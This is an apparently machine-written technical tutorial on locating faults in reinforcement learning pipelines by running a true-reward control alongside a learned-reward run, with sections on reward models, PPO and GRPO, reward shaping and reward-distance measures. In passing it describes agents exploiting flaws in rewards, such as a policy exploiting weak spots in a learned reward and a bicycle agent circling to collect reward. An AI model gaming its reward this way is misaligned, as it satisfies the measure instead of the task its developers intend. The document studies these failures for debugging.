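# Testing reinforcement learning pipelines with a ground-truth reward

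## The parts of a reward-learning pipeline and why its failures are hard to locate

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment (a game, a simulated robot's surroundings, a conversation), receives a number called the reward after its actions, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). One attempt at the task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Many algorithms count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Training involves chance in many places, such as the network's starting weights and the actions the policy samples. A number called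 the seed fixes all of that chance for one run, and two runs that differ only in seed can end very differently.

In textbook problems the environment supplies the reward, but for many practical tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a policy trained on a rough formula will often score well without doing what anyone wanted. Developers therefore fit a reward function, called the learned reward, to human data. The true reward is the function that defines success in the task. The pipeline now contains two learning systems, so if the agent behaves badly, the fault may lie in the learned reward or in the reinforcement learning code that maximises it. To find out which,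 experimenters usually run the same code on the true reward, in a task where they know it.

### Where the reward comes from

The best-known method starts from comparisons. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network assigns a reward to every step, and training adjusts the network until the summed rewards predict the person's choices:

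$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the network's rewards summed over each clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it works like Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two players matters. A clip whose sum is higher by 1 should win about 73% of comparisons, and one whose sum is higher by 3 about 95%. For language models, two responses to the same prompt replace the two clips, and the fitted network is usually called a reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitting as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Adding 10 to both sums changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues set it by rescaling the learned rewards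 to zero mean and constant standard deviation before training on them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out that developers fit the function to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and a function that predicts comparisons well may still produce a poor policy.

A reward can also be learned from demonstrations. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish an expert's actions from the learner's. The policy earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and the two networks take turns updating. In Ho and Ermon's notation, the discriminator's output $D$ is high for the learner, and the policy minimises the cost $\log D$. Later papers often reverse the label, so that $D$ is the probability that an action came from the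 expert, and use $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. An action with $D = 0.9$ then earns 2.3, and one with $D = 0.1$ earns 0.1. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, list $\log D$ as another common reward. Since $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative and $\log D$ is never positive, the choice matters a good deal in tasks where the agent's actions can end the episode. Under either form, the same action can earn different amounts in successive iterations because the discriminator keeps training.

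Some tasks need no reward learner because a program, called a verifier, can check the output. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about language-model training runs that went wrong, gives the examples of a unit test, an exact-match check and an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. For a maths problem, the verifier extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with a stored answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The extraction step is easy to get wrong, and a correct answer in an unexpected format can score 0. When the reward in a run stays at zero, the extractor is one of the first things Verma would check.

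### How the optimiser turns rewards into weight updates

The optimiser, in the sense used here, is the whole reinforcement learning part that turns rewards into a better policy, and not only the gradient method at the end of it. Two algorithms come up constantly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has been a standard choice for games, simulated robots and language models; Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a simplification for language models that first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. Both go round the same loop, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out in detail:

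1. Sample. The current policy plays a batch of episodes, or writes completions to a batch of prompts. The code stores the probability that the policy gave to each action.
2. Score. The learned reward, true reward or verifier assigns its numbers. A language model usually gets one number for a whole completion. Training on a reward model usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.
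3. Compute advantages. An action's advantage is the amount by which it did better than expected.
4. Update. A gradient step makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

PPO and GRPO differ mostly in step 3. PPO trains another network, the value function, to predict the return from each point, and measures each action against that prediction. GRPO drops the value function. It samples several completions for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each completion's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a completion gets the same advantage.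 If all four answers are wrong, the rewards are all equal and contribute no update (code that doesn't guard against division by zero will produce invalid numbers instead).

Step 4 usually reuses a batch for several gradient steps, and the policy changes with each of them. To keep it from moving too far on old samples, both algorithms clip. For each action they maximise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

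where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good action gets no further push once it has become 1.2 times as likely as before, and a bad one gets no further push once it has fallen below 0.8 times. On the very first step $\rho$ is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. That is worth remembering, since it means that broken clipping code can look fine for a while.

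### From the task to the weights

In a pipeline that trains a simulated robot to walk from human comparisons, for example, the physics simulator reports the robot's position and speed and ends the episode if the robot falls. The pipeline stores the policy's episodes, a person compares clips from them, and the reward learner fits a function to the person's answers. Other code then rescales the learned rewards and attaches each one to the right step. The optimiser computes advantages and updates the policy's weights. Finally, an evaluation script runs the policy and reports a score. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the repeating part of the pipeline into trajectory collection, preference elicitation, reward inference and policy optimisation. The repetition makes diagnosis harder because a problem in one stage can affect the next. A weak policy produces uninformative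 clips, the reward learner learns little from them, and the policy stays weak.

The table lists each part with an example fault. Two examples come from Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook. One comes from *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool that monitors training runs for symptoms of known faults.

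| Part | Its job | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Produces observations and ends episodes | The terminal state is missing (Bouchoucha and colleagues) |
| Data | Episodes, demonstrations, comparisons | Raters sometimes answer at random; Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10% chance of it |
| Reward learner | Fits a reward function to the data | The function has weak spots that the policy exploits (Christiano and colleagues) |
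| Joining code | Scales rewards and assigns them to steps or tokens | The reward lands on the last slot of a padded sequence and not on the last generated token (Lambert) |
| Optimiser | Computes advantages and updates weights | Old probabilities stand in for current ones, so $\rho$ stays near 1 and clipping never activates (Lambert) |
| Evaluation | Measures the finished policy | Results on 36 samples came out in a different order on 500 (Verma) |

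A verifier takes the reward learner's place where there is one, and the rest of the table stays as it is.

### Why a low score leaves the fault open

Every fault in the table can produce the same low final score. A benchmark by Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) in *IMITATION*, a software library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, contains an example. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, a random policy scored −356 and an expert 2,408. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a close relative of GAIL, averaged −110 over five seeds. The original AIRL paper had reported good results on an Ant task, but Gleave and colleagues note that it used its own modified version of Ant. The low score could therefore come from a bug in the library or from the difference in environments, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

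We can narrow down the cause of AIRL's −110 on Ant, which is not clear from the score alone, by comparing it with runs in which most of the pipeline stayed the same. The library's AIRL scored 3,444 on another simulated robot, Half Cheetah, where the expert scored 3,465, so the code works on at least one task. GAIL, which in this library shares most of its training code with AIRL and differs only in the discriminator, scored 2,126 on Ant. Unless the two had different settings, the fault is more likely to lie in the form of the AIRL reward than in the shared optimiser.

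Ordinary debugging helps less in reinforcement learning than elsewhere in machine learning, for several reasons listed by Bouchoucha and colleagues. The agent generates its own training data, so an agent that explores badly never meets the situations it needs to learn from, and the data shift as the policy changes. In most deep learning, a falling loss (the quantity that training minimises) is a sign of progress, but in reinforcement learning the loss need not track performance. Results are also noisy across seeds, and faults often raise no error message. In their study with 15 practitioners, participants found 3.6 times as many faults with the debugging tool as by hand, which suggests that people debugging by hand miss most faults. Debugging by hand is also slow, because an optimiser bug can look just like a bug elsewhere in the system. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep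 Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes how a week can pass in overnight runs that each test a new guess.

Failures are even harder to locate because buggy code often still learns something. Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, a guide published by OpenAI, warns that broken reinforcement learning code almost always fails silently, and that code with a breaking bug sometimes works in one environment anyway. The update needs only a rough correlation between advantage and good behaviour to make progress. If the code computes part of the loss on padding, or scales the advantages badly, the gradient gets noisier or smaller, but it may still point roughly the right way, which is enough for an easy task. The developer sees a rising curve that levels off too early, which is also what a hard task or a mediocre reward looks like. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* (2021), a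 programmer's account of training agents for a strategy game, describes two bugs of this kind. In the first, a policy gathered resources well until it began to build new units, then moved randomly, because the code was shuffling the units' position features at every time step. The change in behaviour was at least a clue. The second bug, a single input feature that the author had forgotten to normalise, severely degraded performance and took over a month to find.

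A good score can mislead in the same way. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that when GAIL's reward is always positive, the agent gains reward just by staying alive, which is most of what many standard tasks require. The optimiser can then often solve the task regardless of what the discriminator has learned.

### The basic control

A controlled experiment can help locate the fault. The developer trains again with the true reward in place of the learned one, keeping the environment, the optimiser, its settings and the evaluation the same. This is the true-reward run, and the original is the learned-reward run. If the true-reward run also fails, a bad learned reward cannot be the whole explanation, and the first place to look is the parts that both runs share. If it succeeds where the learned-reward run failed, the more likely causes are the reward learner, its data, and any connecting code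 that only the learned reward passes through.

Christiano and colleagues ran this comparison and added an intermediate case. For their simulated robots, they trained on comparisons from people, on the real reward, and on synthetic labels, which are comparisons made by a program that checks which clip earned more real reward. Synthetic labels still test the reward learner but remove human error, so they help to separate failures caused by bad data from failures caused by bad fitting. On some tasks the agent did better with human feedback than with the real reward, so the true-reward run should not be treated as a ceiling. They attributed this to people's judgements giving more guidance along the way.

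Imitation learning researchers have often done much of this testing already. Ho and Ermon generated their expert demonstrations by running TRPO, PPO's predecessor, on each task's true cost function, and then used TRPO for the policy updates in GAIL. The expert is evidence that this kind of optimiser can solve the task given the right reward, but it does not test the code that joins GAIL's components.

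All of this requires a task with a known true reward. In games, this can be the score or the result, though a reward for winning alone may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. For simulated robots, someone writes the reward function, which in Christiano and colleagues' tasks is a simple function of distances, positions and velocities. Maths problems with known answers come close, as do programming tasks with unit tests, so far as the tests cover what the program should do. Tasks such as holding a helpful conversation or cleaning a table have no known true reward, which is why people learn rewards for them. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, they had no reward function to score it with and could only judge it by watching. A developer in that position has to run the control on a related task, and can rely on the result only as far as the two tasks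 share code and settings and make similar demands on the optimiser.

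## What theory says a true-reward run can and cannot show

The comparison between the two runs rests on one line of algebra. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true return that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy for the task, $\pi_T$ the policy that comes out of the true-reward run, and $\pi_L$ the policy that comes out of the learned-reward run. The developer wants to explain $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_L)$, the gap between the best possible result and the actual one. Adding and subtracting $J(\pi_T)$ splits it in two:

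$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_L) = [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_T)] + [J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_L)]$$

The first bracket is the true return the optimiser fails to achieve even with the right reward. It can't be negative, since no policy has a higher true return than $\pi^*$. The second bracket is the true return lost when the learned reward replaces the true one, and it can be negative. Every term is a true return, so $\pi_L$'s return on the learned reward doesn't appear in either bracket.

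Suppose scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an expert gets 1, with the expert standing in for $\pi^*$, whose score is usually unknown. If the learned-reward run scores 0.30, its gap to the expert is 0.70. A true-reward run that scores 0.95 splits this gap into 0.05 between the expert and the true-reward run, and 0.65 between the two runs. The optimiser can nearly solve the task, and almost all of the loss appears when the learned reward replaces the true one. If the true-reward run scores only 0.35, the split is 0.65 and 0.05. Most of the loss then occurs even with the true reward, so collecting more human comparisons is unlikely to help much yet.

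The second case doesn't show that the learned reward is good, though, because an optimiser that can't get past 0.35 on a perfect reward is a poor test of another reward. If someone fixed the optimiser, the true-reward run might rise to 0.95 while the learned-reward run stayed at 0.30. The second bracket would then be 0.65, even though the learned reward hadn't changed.

### Why the second bracket is not pure reward error

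It is tempting to read the second bracket as the harm done by mistakes in the learned reward. That would be right if the optimiser coped equally well with both rewards. To see what happens otherwise, let $\pi_L^*$ be the best policy for the learned reward, which a perfect optimiser would find. Then

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_L) = [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_L^*)] + [J(\pi_L^*) - J(\pi_L)] - [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_T)]$$

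The first bracket on the right is the reward error, which is the true return that even a perfect optimiser would lose by following the learned reward. The other two brackets are the real optimiser's shortfalls on the learned reward and on the true reward, and they cancel only if they are equal.

In the earlier case, $\pi_T$ scores 0.95 and $\pi_L$ scores 0.30. These scores are consistent with two explanations. If a perfect optimiser would also score 0.30 with the learned reward, the reward error is 0.70 and the learned reward is bad. If a perfect optimiser would score 0.90, the reward error is only 0.10, and the real optimiser falls short by 0.60 with the learned reward and by 0.05 with the true one ($0.10 + 0.60 - 0.05 = 0.65$, the gap between the two scores). The learned reward is then nearly right, but this optimiser performs poorly with it, maybe because the reward values are badly scaled.

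### Rewards with the same best policy can be easier or harder to learn from

The difference can also favour the learned reward. Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, shows how. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy alone. Their answer uses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, with discount factor $\gamma$, the shaped reward is

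$$R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. After discounting, these terms cancel, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_T$ the last. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode, shaping only subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from the return. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount on average and the best policy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives the same argument state by state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the order of the actions can't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment.

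Klassen illustrates the problem with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on each approach. If this reward had been derived from a potential function, the agent would have lost as much reward riding away as it had gained on the approach.

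Shaping can still make learning much easier. If $\Phi(s)$ equalled the best return obtainable from $s$, the immediate shaped reward would on average be 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent could choose well without looking ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms such as Q-learning that estimate the value of each action in each state, shaping produces the same updates as starting those estimates at $\Phi$ instead of zero. A bad potential therefore slows learning. The benefit also depends on the optimiser. A learner that judges each action by the full undiscounted reward for the rest of the episode gains little, because shaping shifts that total by the same amount whichever action it takes.

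A true-reward run can score 0 even when the code is correct. For example, an agent might make ten choices between two options and receive a reward of 1 at the end only if all ten are correct. Random play succeeds on average once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ episodes, or about 49 times in 50,000. If the optimiser updates on batches of 64 episodes, about 94% of the early batches contain no success and give it nothing to learn from. If the developer allows only 1,000 episodes, there is more than a one-in-three chance that random play never succeeds. Branching, a diagnostic task in a later section, poses a similar search problem.

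Now suppose the learned reward pays 0.1 for every correct choice. The best policy is the same, but random play earns 0.5 per episode on average, and almost every batch contains information about which choices pay. The learned-reward run could easily reach 1. The first bracket is then 1, the second is −1, and the total gap is 0. Christiano and colleagues' tasks in which human feedback beat the real reward may be milder cases of this effect. This is another reason not to treat the true-reward run as a ceiling. When that run fails, the cause need not be a bug, so it's worth counting how often the untrained policy earned any reward before searching the code.

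### A reward can suit one optimiser and not another

Partial credit can slow training even when it is accurate. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified language model that chooses among a fixed list of outputs and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. In the simplest version, training raises an output's score at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the others, and the model starts with probability 0.001 on the best and 0.1 on the mediocre one. Their advantages are similar, about 1.8 and 1.6, but the mediocre output's score rises about 89 times as fast because the model produces it much more often. The model comes to produce mostly the mediocre output, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and progress stalls. A reward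 that wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 would prevent this. Shang and colleagues proved that the time this error saves has no upper limit as the best output's starting probability goes to zero.

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. They compared a reward of 0.5 per satisfied constraint with a reward of 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model could learn only that one under partial credit, but it learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two started out about equally likely, both rewards tended to work. In the ten-choice task every choice starts at even odds, so partial credit is safe there. They also found exceptions where the starting odds were unequal but partial credit worked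 and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

The spacing of the rewards matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy gradient training is slow whenever the reward hardly varies across the outputs that the model is likely to produce, even if the reward ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The paper's lower bound on training time scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the bound. In the main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on several learned reward models and on the "true" reward, which was itself a strong reward model called ArmoRM. With all rewards on a common scale, the true reward had a variance of 0.256, while one learned reward model had a variance of 0.630, although it ranked only 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs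 (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training this advantage faded, because the true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, in the runs that used learned rewards. The sign of the second bracket can therefore depend on when the developer stops the run.

The most thorough evidence on hand-designed rewards comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Its agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these functions and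 ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones).

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. On 107 reward functions that human experts had written, the correlation between PPO and A2C, another policy gradient method, was weak (0.25), and the correlations for the other five pairs of algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.13. One function produced an average total of 232,055 with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits only its training data. They also saw it in people's choices. Of 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least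 the easy layouts, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

This result comes from one gridworld, and the size of the effect may not carry over. Part of the disagreement between discount factors probably arises because a new discount factor can change which policy is best for a given reward, rather than from differences in learning. The result still matters for the control, because the "true" reward in a simulated robot task is often a formula that someone adjusted until a particular algorithm learned from it. If a different algorithm scores poorly on that reward, the cause may be a poor fit between the two. Sparse true rewards aren't always the harder choice, though. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the true score itself.

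### Keeping the reward and changing the optimiser

A developer can also make the opposite swap to the true-reward run, keeping the learned reward and replacing the optimiser with one they have better reason to trust. This gives an estimate of $J(\pi_L^*)$, the term in the longer equation above that the two ordinary runs leave unknown.

In a small task, the replacement can be exact planning. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates each state's value from its neighbours until the values settle, which gives the best policy to any accuracy the developer wants. Booth and colleagues used it to check the rewards that their 30 experts submitted. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to a policy as good as the one from the true score, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. One expert gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and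 the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. Debugging the optimiser would not have fixed this, and a better optimiser would only have found the same policy sooner.

Exact planning is impossible for a language model, but best-of-n sampling can partly replace it. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the code keeps the one with the highest score. The developer then measures the true quality of the responses kept. Best-of-n involves no advantages, clipping or weight updates, so bugs in those parts can't affect it. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n, however its scores are spaced. Success with best-of-n is weaker evidence for a reward than success with exact planning, because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the model already writes, and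 with a small $n$ it may never sample the strange outputs that a reward model scores wrongly.

The table assumes that the ordinary learned-reward run has failed and combines the results of the two swaps.

| True reward, usual optimiser | Learned reward, trusted optimiser | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The optimiser copes badly with this particular reward (scale, low variance), or the code joining them is faulty |
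| Succeeds | Fails | The learned reward is wrong |
| Fails | Succeeds | The optimiser has a bug or bad settings |
| Fails | Fails | Both are at fault, or something they share is, such as the environment or the evaluation |

Razin and colleagues' reward with perfect ranking and low variance belongs in the first row, because it would pass a best-of-n test but policy gradient training on it was slow. In the third row, a true reward that comes too rarely could explain the first failure. It could not explain why the usual optimiser also fails on the learned reward, which the trusted optimiser has shown to be usable. In the last row, it helps to run the trusted optimiser on the true reward as well. If that fails too, the developer should suspect the environment, the evaluation or the trusted optimiser itself. If it succeeds, the shared parts are probably sound, and both the usual optimiser and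 the learned reward need work.

### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

Another approach is to compare the learned reward with the true one directly, without running an optimiser. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, argue for this because judging a reward by the policy it trains can mislead in two ways. A good reward looks bad if the optimiser fails, and a bad reward can look good if its errors don't affect what the agent does. For example, if the user ranks states from best to worst as A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, and the error stays hidden until A is out of reach.

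Subtracting one function from the other won't do, since shaping can change every number without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, first removes any shaping. It replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, where $a$ is the action, with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $A$, $S$ and $S'$ are an action and two states drawn at random from fixed distributions. If someone has added a potential to $R$, the terms in the bracket contain the same potential with opposite signs and cancel it. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a sample of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The result is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

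In principle, a small EPIC distance between two rewards guarantees that using the best policy for one instead of the best policy for the other loses little true return. The loss is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the reward and $K$ depends on how well the sampled transitions cover what the two policies do. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is $1{,}600K\lVert R\rVert_2$, so the bound guarantees a small loss only when the distance is tiny.

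The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated maze, training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. Policies trained on two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward scored −5.5 and −5.6, while policies trained on two AIRL rewards at 0.57 and 0.78 scored −27.3 and −30.7. Yet the policies that AIRL had originally trained alongside those two rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, so a developer looking only at the original runs would have thought the rewards were fine.

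A distance computed on the wrong transitions can be as misleading as a training run. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward to defeat their measure. It matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance was only 0.017 on transitions from random play, which seldom reaches that spot, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert play. Policies trained on this reward scored −30.4.

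Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC bounds the wrong quantity, because its bound does not measure the loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. Their family of measures uses the environment's transitions, and they proved that it bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so that loss is small if and only if the distance is small. They compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.778. DARD, an earlier measure that also uses the transitions, reached 0.782, and a STARC measure reached 0.856.

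In larger tasks, sampling error can distort the estimated distance between two rewards. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it at about 0.9, although the correct distance is 0. Their estimates still ranked the rewards they tested correctly. Wang, Ou and colleagues report an incorrect ranking in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. On the Half Cheetah robot, their STARC estimate put a harmless shaped copy further from the true reward than a version with a small bonus for an unrelated goal.

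All of these measures need the true reward, as the true-reward run does. Wang and colleagues' alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, needs only pairs of trajectories labelled by which is better. It treats the better trajectories as expert behaviour and uses them to estimate the value of each action. Starting from a policy that imitates the worse trajectories, it makes a series of small improvements, which produces a sequence of policies ordered from worst to best. It then scores sample episodes from each policy with the candidate reward and computes the rank correlation between those scores and the policies' order. In a gridworld task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the true reward and a shaped copy both scored 0.98, versions with a small and a large bonus for a distracting goal scored 0.64 and 0.48, and a constant reward scored −0.94. The order of the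 policies is only as reliable as the estimated action values, which Wang and colleagues warn can be poor when there are few comparisons. They also assume that the better trajectories come from an optimal policy, which is often untrue of human comparison data.

None of these measures is designed to predict whether a given optimiser can learn from the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates rewards by how well they rank trajectories, partly because training is expensive, and describes its aim as producing aligned rewards "rather than reward functions that can train policies". EPIC assigns a distance of 0 between the end-only reward in the ten-choice task and any shaped version of it, although Q-learning may learn quickly from one and hardly at all from the other. Shang and colleagues tried to account for the optimiser by adjusting ranking accuracy,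 the usual score for reward models, to ignore mistakes unlikely to affect training. They trained four language models on 13 reward models each. The adjusted scores usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. For now, developers still have to run a particular optimiser on a reward to find out whether it can learn from that reward.

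## Designing the control: what to hold fixed, how many runs, what counts as a pass

A true-reward run is easy to interpret only if the reward is the one thing that differs from the learned-reward run, and if the developer decided beforehand what result would count as a failure. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Choose a task with a known true reward, on which an expert or some trusted code has already reached a good score.
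2. Fix every setting except the reward.
3. Feed the true reward through the same code that carries the learned reward.
4. Choose the pass criterion and the number of seeds before starting the first run.
5. Run the true reward, and move on to learned rewards only when it passes.

### What has to match

A mismatch in one setting can matter more than the reward does. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, changed one setting at a time in standard algorithms for simulated robots and found large effects from several of them. The two runs should share at least the following:

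- The environment version, including the episode length and the conditions that end an episode. A mismatch here was one possible cause of AIRL's low score on Ant.
- The observations. If the developer lets the policy see a variable that the true reward depends on, such as the distance to a goal, only in the true-reward run, that run is solving an easier task.
- The network. With PPO on Half Cheetah, Henderson and colleagues got an average return of 2,201 from a policy network with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 from one with layers of 400 and 300, with the other settings at their defaults.
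- The budget, in environment steps or prompts and also in gradient updates. A learned-reward run may use up steps collecting clips before the policy learns anything. The budget also has to allow for flat stretches. In Verma's language-model runs, the reward curve trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps are no reason to stop.
- Exploration, which covers action noise, sampling temperature and any entropy bonus (extra reward for keeping the policy random). The bonus competes with the main reward, so its effect depends on how large that reward is.
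- The evaluation script. One of Verma's trained models beat its starting point by 16.7 points when it always chose the likeliest token, and lost to it by 23.6 points when it was allowed to reason at length first.

Reward scale is harder to match because the true reward and the learned one are usually in different units. Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards by a constant when training with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control. On Half Cheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. The effect varied across environments, so no single scale can be assumed to work in all of them.

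The simplest solution is to apply the same normalisation to both rewards. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's early code for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes one such procedure. The code scores samples from the initial model, before reinforcement learning, computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and replaces every reward $r$ with $(r-\mu)/\sigma$. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the initial model is right 20% of the time. Then $\mu = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, so a right answer gets a reward of 2 and a wrong one gets −0.5. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the best policy here, but it can in tasks where the agent can end the episode early.

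The reward scale also sets the effective strength of the drift penalty for language models, usually called the KL penalty. This penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With $\beta = 0.05$, the raw verifier's gap of 1 between right and wrong answers can offset the penalty for a divergence of 20, while the normalised gap of 2.5 can offset the penalty for 50, so two runs with the same $\beta$ can allow very different amounts of change. Some code also adjusts $\beta$ during training. In the OpenAI code that Hugging Face studied, $\beta$ starts at 0.15, rises when the divergence is above a target of 6 and falls when it is below, so two runs with identical configuration files can finish with different values of $\beta$. The simplest choice for the control is to fix $\beta$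 and log the divergence in both runs.

Fixed penalties written into the code cause a similar problem. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) give a score of −1 to any summary that lacks the end-of-text marker. That is a heavy penalty when a verifier returns 0 or 1. But one of their reward models gave −3.4 to a complete summary, so a summary without the marker would have scored higher.

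### Sending the true reward through the same code

In many simulators, the quickest way to get a true-reward run is to use the reward the environment already returns. This skips the code that attaches a learned reward to the agent's steps, so the run can pass while that code is broken.

For example, the documentation for imitation, the library that Gleave and colleagues benchmarked, describes a single training script for both kinds of run. If the user supplies a saved reward, the script wraps the environment so that the saved reward replaces the original. Otherwise, the agent trains on the environment's own reward. A fairer control would also pass the true reward through the wrapper, as a function. According to imitation's *Developer Guide*, the wrapper accepts any reward function and stores the environment's original reward alongside. Before any training, the developer can then check that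 the two rewards agree at every step, which would catch a reward attached to the wrong step. According to the documentation, the script's reward normalisation may also be redundant if the learned reward is already normalised.

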